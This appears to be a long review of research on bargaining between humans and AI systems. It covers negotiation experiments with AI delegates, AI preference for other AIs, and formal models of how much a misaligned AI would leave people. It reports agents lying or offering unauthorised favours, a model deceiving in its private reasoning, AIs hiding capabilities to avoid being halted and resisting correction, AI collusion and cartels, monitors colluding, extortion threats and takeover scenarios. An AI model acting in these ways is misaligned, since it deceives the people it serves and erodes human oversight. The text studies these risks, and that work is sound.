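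Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

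People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

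This supports the worry that people who get good negotiators late will lose out, perhaps without knowing it. An AI with its own goals could gain in the same way from people with weaker delegates. But the advantage came from using a better model, so people could remove it by using one just as good. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and tougher markets could produce larger or smaller gaps.

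The closest example of an AI with its own wants was an agent whose owner told it to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Another agent bought a snowboard identical to one its owner already had. Mistakes like this also account for the lost value in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The paper leaves markets that mix humans and AIs for later work.

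### Favours that nobody authorised

Delegates can also promise things their owners never agreed to. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company where four employees' agents had to assign the employees to two tasks. Alice and Carol had each told colleagues privately that they didn't want to work with Bob, who had harassed them, but one of them had to. Their agents could read these messages and had instructions to keep them confidential, while another agent kept asking for reasons.

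Across nine models, 31 of the 180 agents for Alice and Carol offered the other employee a favour, such as reviewing her work or handing over a project. Neither employee had authorised any of these offers. One agent promised access to meetings that its own employee didn't attend. Eleven of Claude Opus 5's 20 agents offered favours, the most of any model, while none of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The favours almost never mattered, as an agent mentioned one among its reasons for giving way in only one run.

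The agents mostly held out for what the employees they represented wanted, instead of trading favours at those employees' expense, as they might in an alliance of AIs against people. With models that anyone can download, only 16 of 70 runs ended with a valid assignment. Fearon suggested drawing lots when a prize can't be divided, and some agents proposed tossing a coin. The others usually refused, and in one of the two runs where they tossed a coin, the loser ignored the result.

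The agents were often dishonest in serving their employees. Of the agents running on these downloadable models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to. An AI with goals of its own could use the same methods, spending its owner's time or money to win allies. These results don't establish whether it would, since they all come from one scenario in which the employees had a serious reason to refuse.

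### People against language models

In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AIs play to win for themselves in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. The first to succeed wins. Players can negotiate in private and promise each other troops, information or peace, but they don't have to keep their word.

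Forty students and faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AIs, and won 41.5% of them. The researchers then ran AI-only games from the same starting positions, in which a mix of six models won 22.0%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%, which is not statistically different from the human win rate.

People were tougher negotiators than the AIs. They reached a deal in 83.5% of their negotiations, while the mix of models playing other AIs did so in 94.0%. People accepted 56% of deals without making a counteroffer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 80%. People also gave away less, promising troops in about one in every 16 deals, while the mixed models did so in more than one in every three.

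People and the mixed models kept their promises at similar rates, 65% and 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 78%, significantly more than people did, but its private reasoning showed that it had tried to deceive the other player in 31% of its negotiations. O'Neill and colleagues couldn't measure this for people because they couldn't read people's private reasoning.

Talks between AIs ended in agreement more often than talks between AIs and people. Dai would have predicted this, but it happened because the AIs were readier to agree, not because of merging or reading code. That readiness made them lose games. When the researchers told agents to demand more, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Agents that couldn't negotiate at all won only 12.3% of their games.

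The AIs probably learned their softness when developers trained them to be helpful. If one instruction can weaken it, people shouldn't count on it in an AI with its own goals. The experiment also can't show whether people would have joined forces against the AIs, because no game had more than one human player. Since only one player could win, every alliance had to end in betrayal or defeat, which isn't true of most deals.

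### Do AIs favour other AIs?

People seem to prefer human partners, and AIs might have a similar preference for each other. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. The models tended to choose the AI's version. Laurito and colleagues warned that AIs making economic decisions could end up discriminating against humans in general.

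*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the results. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. But the models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing. The estimated extra preference was about 2 percentage points, which could be chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed one of 5 points. The models therefore tend to prefer the same prose, whichever of them wrote it. This puts people who write their own pitches at a disadvantage, but they could get the same advantage by asking a model to write for them.

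Other researchers have told models whether they are dealing with AIs or humans. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 models questions with one correct answer, after showing them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. Labelling the other participants as AIs raised the rate to 17.4%. Labelling them as human gave a rate of 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels. Neither label had a significant effect when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

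A meaningless label affected models more than the label "human" did. When Soffer and colleagues assigned models to a "blue" group, the models followed a "green" majority only 4.2% of the time.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when 64 agents divided points between members of two arbitrary groups. The agents favoured their own group over other agents, but the bias disappeared when they learned that the other group was human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm that applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with people. A misaligned AI might not have that norm. None of these tests gave an AI anything to gain by choosing another AI over a person, so they are weak evidence about whom it would pick as an ally.

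#### Cooperating with a similar mind

AIs could also have a selfish reason to cooperate with each other. If an AI expects another to reason as it does, it may conclude that they will both cooperate or both defect. If it expects the other to match its choice with probability s and defect otherwise, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1 under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier, so it cooperates if s is above one third. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

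*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which studies people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI partner, cites several earlier findings that language models cooperate much more than humans. Newer models cooperate less in a one-off game. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models, and all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time when they were told nothing about their similarity to the other player.

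The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change coming before 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped cooperating above that. The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs. As the stated similarity rose, the reasoning more often included the idea that similar players will choose alike.

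Of these results, this one has the clearest implications for AIs with their own goals, because the method requires the players to reason similarly but not to share goals. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples could both reason this way if their training was similar. Humans would find it harder to qualify as similar. But the method is easy to abuse, because some models responded even to similarity scores based on random noise, and a cheat could fake a high score. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, which would limit the method's use in a large coalition.

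### Comparing the pairings

Only the chip-trading game has scores for people alone, AIs alone and people with delegates. People alone captured 54% of the possible gains, AIs in a simulation captured 60%, and people with access to delegates captured about 62%. The AIs' lead over unaided people is modest, and delegates may be enough to close it. However, these figures are group totals, and the AIs had no conflicting goals of their own, so the figures don't measure how much a human would get from a deal with a misaligned AI.

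| Pairing | What made deals easier | What made deals harder | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI–AI | AIs closed 94% of their negotiations (O'Neill and colleagues). Most models cooperated with a partner they believed was very similar (Kundu and colleagues). | Most models defected in a one-off game when nobody mentioned similarity (Kundu and colleagues). | Whether AIs would cooperate for goals that nobody assigned to them |
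| AI–human | People and the best model won equally often, and people closed 83.5% of their negotiations with AIs (O'Neill and colleagues). | People offered less to players labelled AI (Godazgar and colleagues). | How people would fare against a far more capable AI |
| Human–human, in person | People preferred partners labelled human (Godazgar and colleagues). | Cautious, equal swaps left 46% of the possible gains unclaimed (Zhu and colleagues). | Whether people would unite against AI opponents |
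| Human–human, through delegates | Access to delegates may have added 8 points to a group's gains (Zhu and colleagues). | Weaker models got worse terms (Anthropic), and most groups of agents failed to agree on an assignment (Taraz and colleagues). | Whether a delegate's skill outweighs the cost of its label |

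## Whether more efficient bargains leave humans better off

In the chip-trading game, a player who turned down every swap kept the chips they started with. People who bargain with powerful AIs may not have that option. If the AIs can take or damage what people own, refusing a deal could leave people with much less than they had before the AIs arrived, so they might rationally accept terms that make them poorer.

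A commenter on Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) gave the example of an AI that could profit from secretly releasing a pandemic. Suppose people have 100 units and would lose 60 in the pandemic, while the AI would gain 10. With good tools for negotiating and keeping promises, people could pay the AI 30 to hold back. They would then have 70 instead of 40, and the AI would have 30 instead of 10. The payment prevents a bargaining failure, as a peace deal does in Fearon's model, but it leaves people with less than the 100 they had before the AI could threaten them. Another AI could make the same threat five minutes later. The commenter added that the terms would get worse as the AIs stood to lose less from a war, until they offered people a painless death in return for not resisting, which could still be better for both sides than a war.

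Barnett granted that AIs might sometimes extort people. But he expected people to end up better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. People might have a comfortable retirement even if they didn't get everything they wanted. Whether he is right depends on how much of the new wealth AIs would have reason to leave to people.

### A model of what AIs would leave to people

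Earlier work on bargaining between humans and AIs mostly compared peace with war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares the peaceful deal with the world before AI. A party's baseline is what it would have if the other party didn't exist. Bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if no deal were reached, and this may be lower than its baseline. Better coordination could therefore remove every bargaining failure and still leave humans below their baseline.

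In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The result depends largely on five quantities, each between 0 and 1 in the examples here.

| Quantity | Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's independence | θ | How much of its full productivity the AI would keep without people's help |
| Humans' cost of conflict | δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
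| The AI's cost of conflict | γ | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
| The AI's bargaining power | p | Advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit |
| The AI's care for humans | α | The weight the AI puts on human welfare instead of its own goal |

If people hold a share x of the resources, their welfare is

1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>,

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold everything and s is 1, which gives them a welfare of 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, s is 10 and people reach 0.63 with only a tenth of the resources.

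The AI's output is proportional to the resources it keeps, but to be fully productive it must leave people enough to sustain the human labour and institutions it relies on.

#### While the AI needs people

Suppose an AI doesn't care about people at all and its full output is 100. If its independence is 0.8, it can produce 80 alone. If it leaves people a share of the resources, it loses that share of its output but keeps their help, so it will accept any human share below 20%. People need 10% to be as well off as before, so any share between 10% and 20% benefits both sides. If the AI's independence is 0.95, it can produce 95 alone and will leave people less than 5%, which isn't enough.

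The limit is 0.9, provided that sustaining human labour and institutions takes no more than a tenth of the resources. If it took a fifth, the limit would be 0.8.

Greater capability alone would not reduce the share of output an AI could spare for people. An AI ten times as capable would produce 1,000 with people's help and 800 without it, so it could still spare a fifth. The partnership would end if AIs no longer needed people, which might happen once AIs can do all human work and robots can build chips and power stations. Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent as they improve, but this may be wrong because new tasks for people might keep appearing.

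Similar partnerships have ended when one side stopped needing the other. Most complex cells depend on mitochondria, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work. People needed far fewer horses once they had tractors and cars, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

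Even an AI that needs nothing from people may have reason to avoid a fight with them. If it produced 100 units and people could destroy 20 of them, it would leave people up to 20% of the resources. But if its output grew to 1,000 units and people could still destroy only 20, it would leave them no more than 2%. Mohseni doesn't call such a relationship mutually beneficial, even when it protects people, because the AI would do better if people weren't there.

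#### When only care is left

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, they stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Leaving them a tenth of the resources costs an AI of capability κ an output of κ/10, and it provides human welfare of 0.63. The AI's care must therefore be at least

(κ/10) / (κ/10 + 0.63).

Under any bargaining procedure, the AI needs care of at least 0.61 when capability is 10 and at least 0.94 when capability is 100. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs 0.73 and 0.96 respectively.

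The exact figures depend on the units for welfare and output, so no one could measure an AI's care as "0.94". The trend is more informative. If the value of extra resources to the AI, relative to their benefit to people, keeps growing as the AI becomes more capable, the care required approaches 1.

An AI might also care about the wrong thing. Suppose its care is 0.95, slightly above the minimum of 0.94, but is directed at a measurable proxy for human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction. If only half of that measure responds to actual welfare, the AI bargains like one whose care is about 0.90, which is below the minimum.

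### How coordination changes the split

An AI may still depend heavily on people and leave them worse off than before. For example, an AI might not care about people and have an independence of only 0.5. In this example, people will keep working for it only if they get at least 5% of the resources, and if bargaining broke down, their welfare would fall to half its pre-AI level. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to this case. To be as well off as they were before AI, people need 10% of the resources, which corresponds to a welfare of 0.63.

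| Who is bargaining | People's share | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| AIs compete for people's help | 50% | 0.99 |
| One AI or a united group, with bargaining power of 0.5 | 18% | 0.84 |
| One AI or a united group, with bargaining power of 0.9 | 7.7% | 0.53 |
| One AI or a united group, with nearly all the bargaining power | 5% | 0.39 |
| Groups of people undercut each other | equivalent to 3.8% | 0.32 |

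A tool that lets an AI bind itself to a final demand raises the AI's bargaining power, which lowers people's share in the table. People fall below their baseline when that power exceeds about 0.82. The same tool can help people if they are the ones who commit. With the AI's bargaining power at 0.1, they would get about 32%. But people usually have to agree among themselves before they can make a joint demand, so a single AI has a head start.

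Mohseni also ran the model on 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62% of them, there was a deal that would leave both sides above their baselines, but an uncaring AI and people reached one in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely a good outcome is.

#### Cartels of AIs

Competition helps people most in this example. If people can work with only one of several AIs, the AIs keep raising their offers until winning people's help is worth no more to an AI than losing it. With an independence of 0.5, this happens when people's share reaches 50%. If the AIs agree not to outbid each other, that share could fall to 18% or less. A tool that helps AIs form such a cartel could reduce people's share more than one that makes each AI a better negotiator.

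Pricing experiments give some idea of how hard this would be. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two patient sellers running on a DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to settle into collusion. Three sellers took 208 rounds, four took 542, and five had still not colluded after 1,000.

Better tools could make it easier for sellers to collude. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, describes an experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly improved the advice it gave to two competing sellers. The sellers learned to collude reliably, and the advice also worked in markets the model hadn't used to develop it.

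*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone don't prove a cartel could survive its members' temptation to undercut one another, because they must also be ready to punish undercutting. An AI cartel facing humanity would likewise need to punish any member that offered people better terms. Davidson hoped to exploit this weakness by making deals with one of the plotters. It would matter much less if the AIs could bind themselves in advance, or if they were copies that bargained as one party.

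Even intense competition can't make AIs need people. The most that competing AIs will offer is 1 − θ, where θ is their independence, so the offer is at most 20% when θ is 0.8 and nothing when θ is 1. This limits Davidson's argument in the long run. People can auction their support only while it is worth something to the winning bidder, for example because they could decide the outcome of a fight between two AIs.

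#### Cartels of people

People can also lose their leverage by competing with each other. Suppose AIs can't manage without a certain material, and any of several countries can supply all of it. Each country would rather undercut the others than sell nothing, so the price falls until the supplier gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. In the table, that leaves the suppliers with half their pre-AI welfare.

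The countries could avoid this by selling jointly and dividing the proceeds, if they could stop each other from making side deals. Tools that help them verify sales and enforce the agreement would then protect people. These tools could also be used to run a cartel, so antitrust law might forbid companies from selling jointly in this way.

A human cartel may not protect everyone. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI needs, such as chips and data centres. Even if the AI doesn't care about humans, this elite stays above its baseline until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs the AI's care to be 0.81 to stay above its own baseline, even when the AI's independence is only 0.5. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, which fits people who are easy to replace. Their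 safety would then depend partly on whether the elite shares its gains.

### When power is shifting

So far we have assumed that the AI's strength is fixed. Goldstein expects it to grow because developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as systems get larger, and AIs help to build better AIs. A deal that both sides like today may then fail because people expect the AI to demand better terms later.

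Suppose people and an AI divide 100 in each of two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner gets everything in both years, but each side loses 10. People have a 70% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to them. By next year their chance will have fallen to 10%. The AI could then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight, so people could bargain for at most 20. Even if the AI gave them all 100 this year, their total would be only 120, so they fight now.

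Both sides would prefer a deal that gives people 70 each year. Over the two years, people would get 140 instead of 130, and the AI would get 60 instead of the 50 it expects from a fight. But the deal requires the AI to make a binding commitment now about what it will do next year.

The size and speed of the shift matter. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50%, a fight next year would still be worth 40 to them. The AI could then keep the peace without a binding promise by giving them 100 now and at least 40 later. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a country acting before its rival could suddenly gain power.

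#### Deals that change the balance

Some compromises cause the power shift that people are trying to avoid. An AI may want the right to improve itself to pursue its goals more effectively, but letting it improve even a little shifts power towards it. An off switch shifts power the other way, because an AI that accepts one is weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein doesn't see an obvious halfway point in either dispute.

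The two sides also might not know how to limit a war once it began. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too.

Human armies often gain that confidence by respecting familiar boundaries, such as coastlines and the difference between soldiers and civilians. These boundaries work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating substitutes, perhaps by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by announcing in advance which data centre people would destroy if AIs attacked a particular city.

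People may also be too confident to negotiate. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so there is no past conflict from which to judge the odds, and officials who expect AIs always to obey may think humans can't lose. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI abilities, war games, and limits on how fast those abilities grow.

A reader objected that neither humans nor AIs would act as a single party. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only that one AI, or several acting together, gain enough power to compete with human states.

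#### Why early commitments are worth more

Instead of going to war, people in Mohseni's version of the problem can halt the move to a more capable AI and keep their current deal. They will do so if they expect the next deal to be worse for them, even when some other deal would make both sides better off.

In one example, an AI's capability would rise from 2 to 100. If its care is 0.8, people start with all the resources and a welfare of 0.95. After the rise, resources held by people would be productive enough that 30% would give them the same welfare. The AI could use the other 70% to produce 70, whereas before the rise it could have produced at most 2. But if the AI can't promise people the 30%, they may stop the rise, and both sides would lose the opportunity.

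Mohseni calculated how often wasteful halts occur across different levels of later independence and bargaining power. They occurred in 65% of cases with an uncaring AI and in 86% when the AI's care was 0.8. Moderate care made halts more common because it gave people a better deal at the start, so they had more to lose. The share fell to 43% when care was 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 or above.

If the AI can commit, before the change, to giving people a future share, people stop the change only when no deal could make one side better off without hurting the other. The AI can also make a binding promise later, but by then it has more power over the terms. People therefore have reason to build commitment devices while they can still stop the change.

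An early commitment device isn't necessarily safe, because the AI it binds may later be clever enough to find a way round it. An AI that can commit to leaving people 30% can also commit to giving them no more than 5%. An early agreement protects people only if it settles their share before the AI can make such a demand.

The model also assumes that people can halt the AI without a fight. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an AI that expects an imminent human attack has more reason to strike first. If the AI would gain from fighting even when people trusted it, conflict is the only stable outcome. If it would lose by fighting people who trusted it, both conflict and peace are stable, but peace lasts only while each side expects the other to keep it.

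An AI could try to convince people that it would use its future power gently, but words alone would do little, because a ruthless AI would say the same thing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a similar problem between states, in which a country about to gain a decisive advantage tries to signal that it won't abuse that advantage.

#### Knowing when to halt

People also need to know how capable the AI has become. Suppose they halt every AI they find to be highly capable, and continuing is worth 100 to such an AI. If tests catch 70% of AIs that hide their abilities, the expected gain from hiding is 30, so the AI will hide unless the other drawbacks of hiding outweigh that gain. If better tests catch 98%, the expected gain falls to 2, and much smaller drawbacks are enough to make hiding not worthwhile.

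Mohseni shows that, as long as highly capable AIs aren't too common, well-meaning ones have the same incentive to hide their capabilities as misaligned ones. People then can't infer an AI's goals from the fact that it hid them. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone. A confidential auditor could help if it made hiding harder, but people would also need a way to let trustworthy AIs continue, because otherwise an AI would still lose by being honest.

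### Reasons to expect better

#### Goals that can be satisfied

The requirement for nearly perfect care assumes that the AI can always use more resources. If the value of its goal doesn't grow with its capability, much less care is enough. Mohseni compared the two assumptions for AIs that were highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could greatly harm people. The median care required was 0.98 when the value of the goal grew with capability and 0.51 when it didn't.

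This is part of the appeal of Forethought's proposal to train AIs that value each extra unit of resources less than the last. But *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* notes that developers can afford to train AIs only on small gambles. The AIs' caution would have to carry over to astronomically large gambles.

Developers could also satisfy some of the wishes they didn't intend an AI to have, when doing so takes few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends this for an AI that mostly wants to help but does careless safety work because it is too eager for a high score. Giving it the score might let it concentrate on the work. This AI can't yet overpower its developers, so the case offers less reassurance about later AIs.

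Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a powerful AI would be satisfied for long. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that a single goal without a limit is enough to make an AI want everything. Even an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could use more resources to check the car's colour and protect it from anyone with blue paint. Their argument is a good reason to distrust goals that merely sound modest. It is weaker for AIs that also place rapidly diminishing value on extra certainty, if developers can build them.

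People may also value being able to correct the AI, which even an AI with a limited goal has reason to resist. In one version of the model, the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and no amount of consumption can make up for losing all control. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to leave them in full control. Suppose control makes up 30% of human welfare and the AI can fully achieve its goal if left alone. Its care must then be at least 0.5 if people with full control would correct it with probability 0.3, and at least 0.67 if that probability is 0.6.

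#### Growth

Growth lets people maintain their position with fewer resources. If resources in human hands become another ten times as productive while the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100, people need only 1% of the resources to match their old position. The minimum care then stays at 0.61 instead of rising to 0.94. But people will always need some land, food and energy, so the amount of resources they need can't keep shrinking forever.

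An AI that doesn't care about humans wouldn't have a reason to help them just because it would lose little by doing so. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. In proportion, this is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. He could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would give it to any stranger who asked.

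Trade might give AIs a reason to leave humans better off. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AIs were better at everything, because the supply of AI would be limited and AIs would concentrate on their most valuable work. Smith allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, because it might then be profitable to starve people to make more AI. More precisely, under Mohseni's condition, trade protects people only if their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they need to stay at their baseline.

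#### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that gets what it wants elsewhere might end a useful partnership with people without taking anything from them. Mohseni accepts that humans would then lose nothing from conflict and, even without a deal, would keep the standard of living they had before the partnership.

Barnett thinks that AIs would have less reason to harm people as people became less important. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today, but they might if they ran the world's major governments. Humans often destroy wild animals' habitats without meaning the animals any harm, but Barnett expects people to do better than wild animals because people can negotiate and make agreements.

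Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could use both Earth and the rest of space, and would start on Earth. People too unimportant to be targets themselves are still at risk if they own something useful to an AI. An AI could also harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. The strength of Barnett's case therefore depends on what AIs want and how soon they can get it elsewhere.

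#### Institutions

In the model, law could protect people in two ways. It can keep trade going while AIs still need people, as Salib and Goldstein propose, or it can penalise robbing people, as Hanson hopes a law shared with AIs would do. Once AIs are fully independent of people, only the penalty can work. In the example where people need a tenth of the resources, it would have to exceed a tenth of an AI's full output.

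Someone has to impose that penalty. If people do, they need to keep enough power to enforce it against AIs that may be far more capable than they are. If other AIs do, people depend on those AIs' goals. A rule built into the AI would be a form of alignment. If AIs remain obedient tools, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls them, so everyone else depends on how much the controllers care about them.

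A further difficulty with Assadi's suggestion that AIs police each other is that an AI that leaves people a tenth of its resources grows more slowly than one that keeps everything. But if monitors catch half of the AIs that leave people nothing, and take 30% of the resources from each one they catch, the expected penalty is 15%. This is more than the 10% these AIs keep by being selfish, so they do worse and gradually disappear.

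Suppose the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, and selfish monitors ignore each other's offences. The chance of getting caught then falls as selfish AIs become more common. In this example, selfish AIs die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it. Better tools for detecting and punishing offences would raise that threshold, but only if the monitors used them. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.
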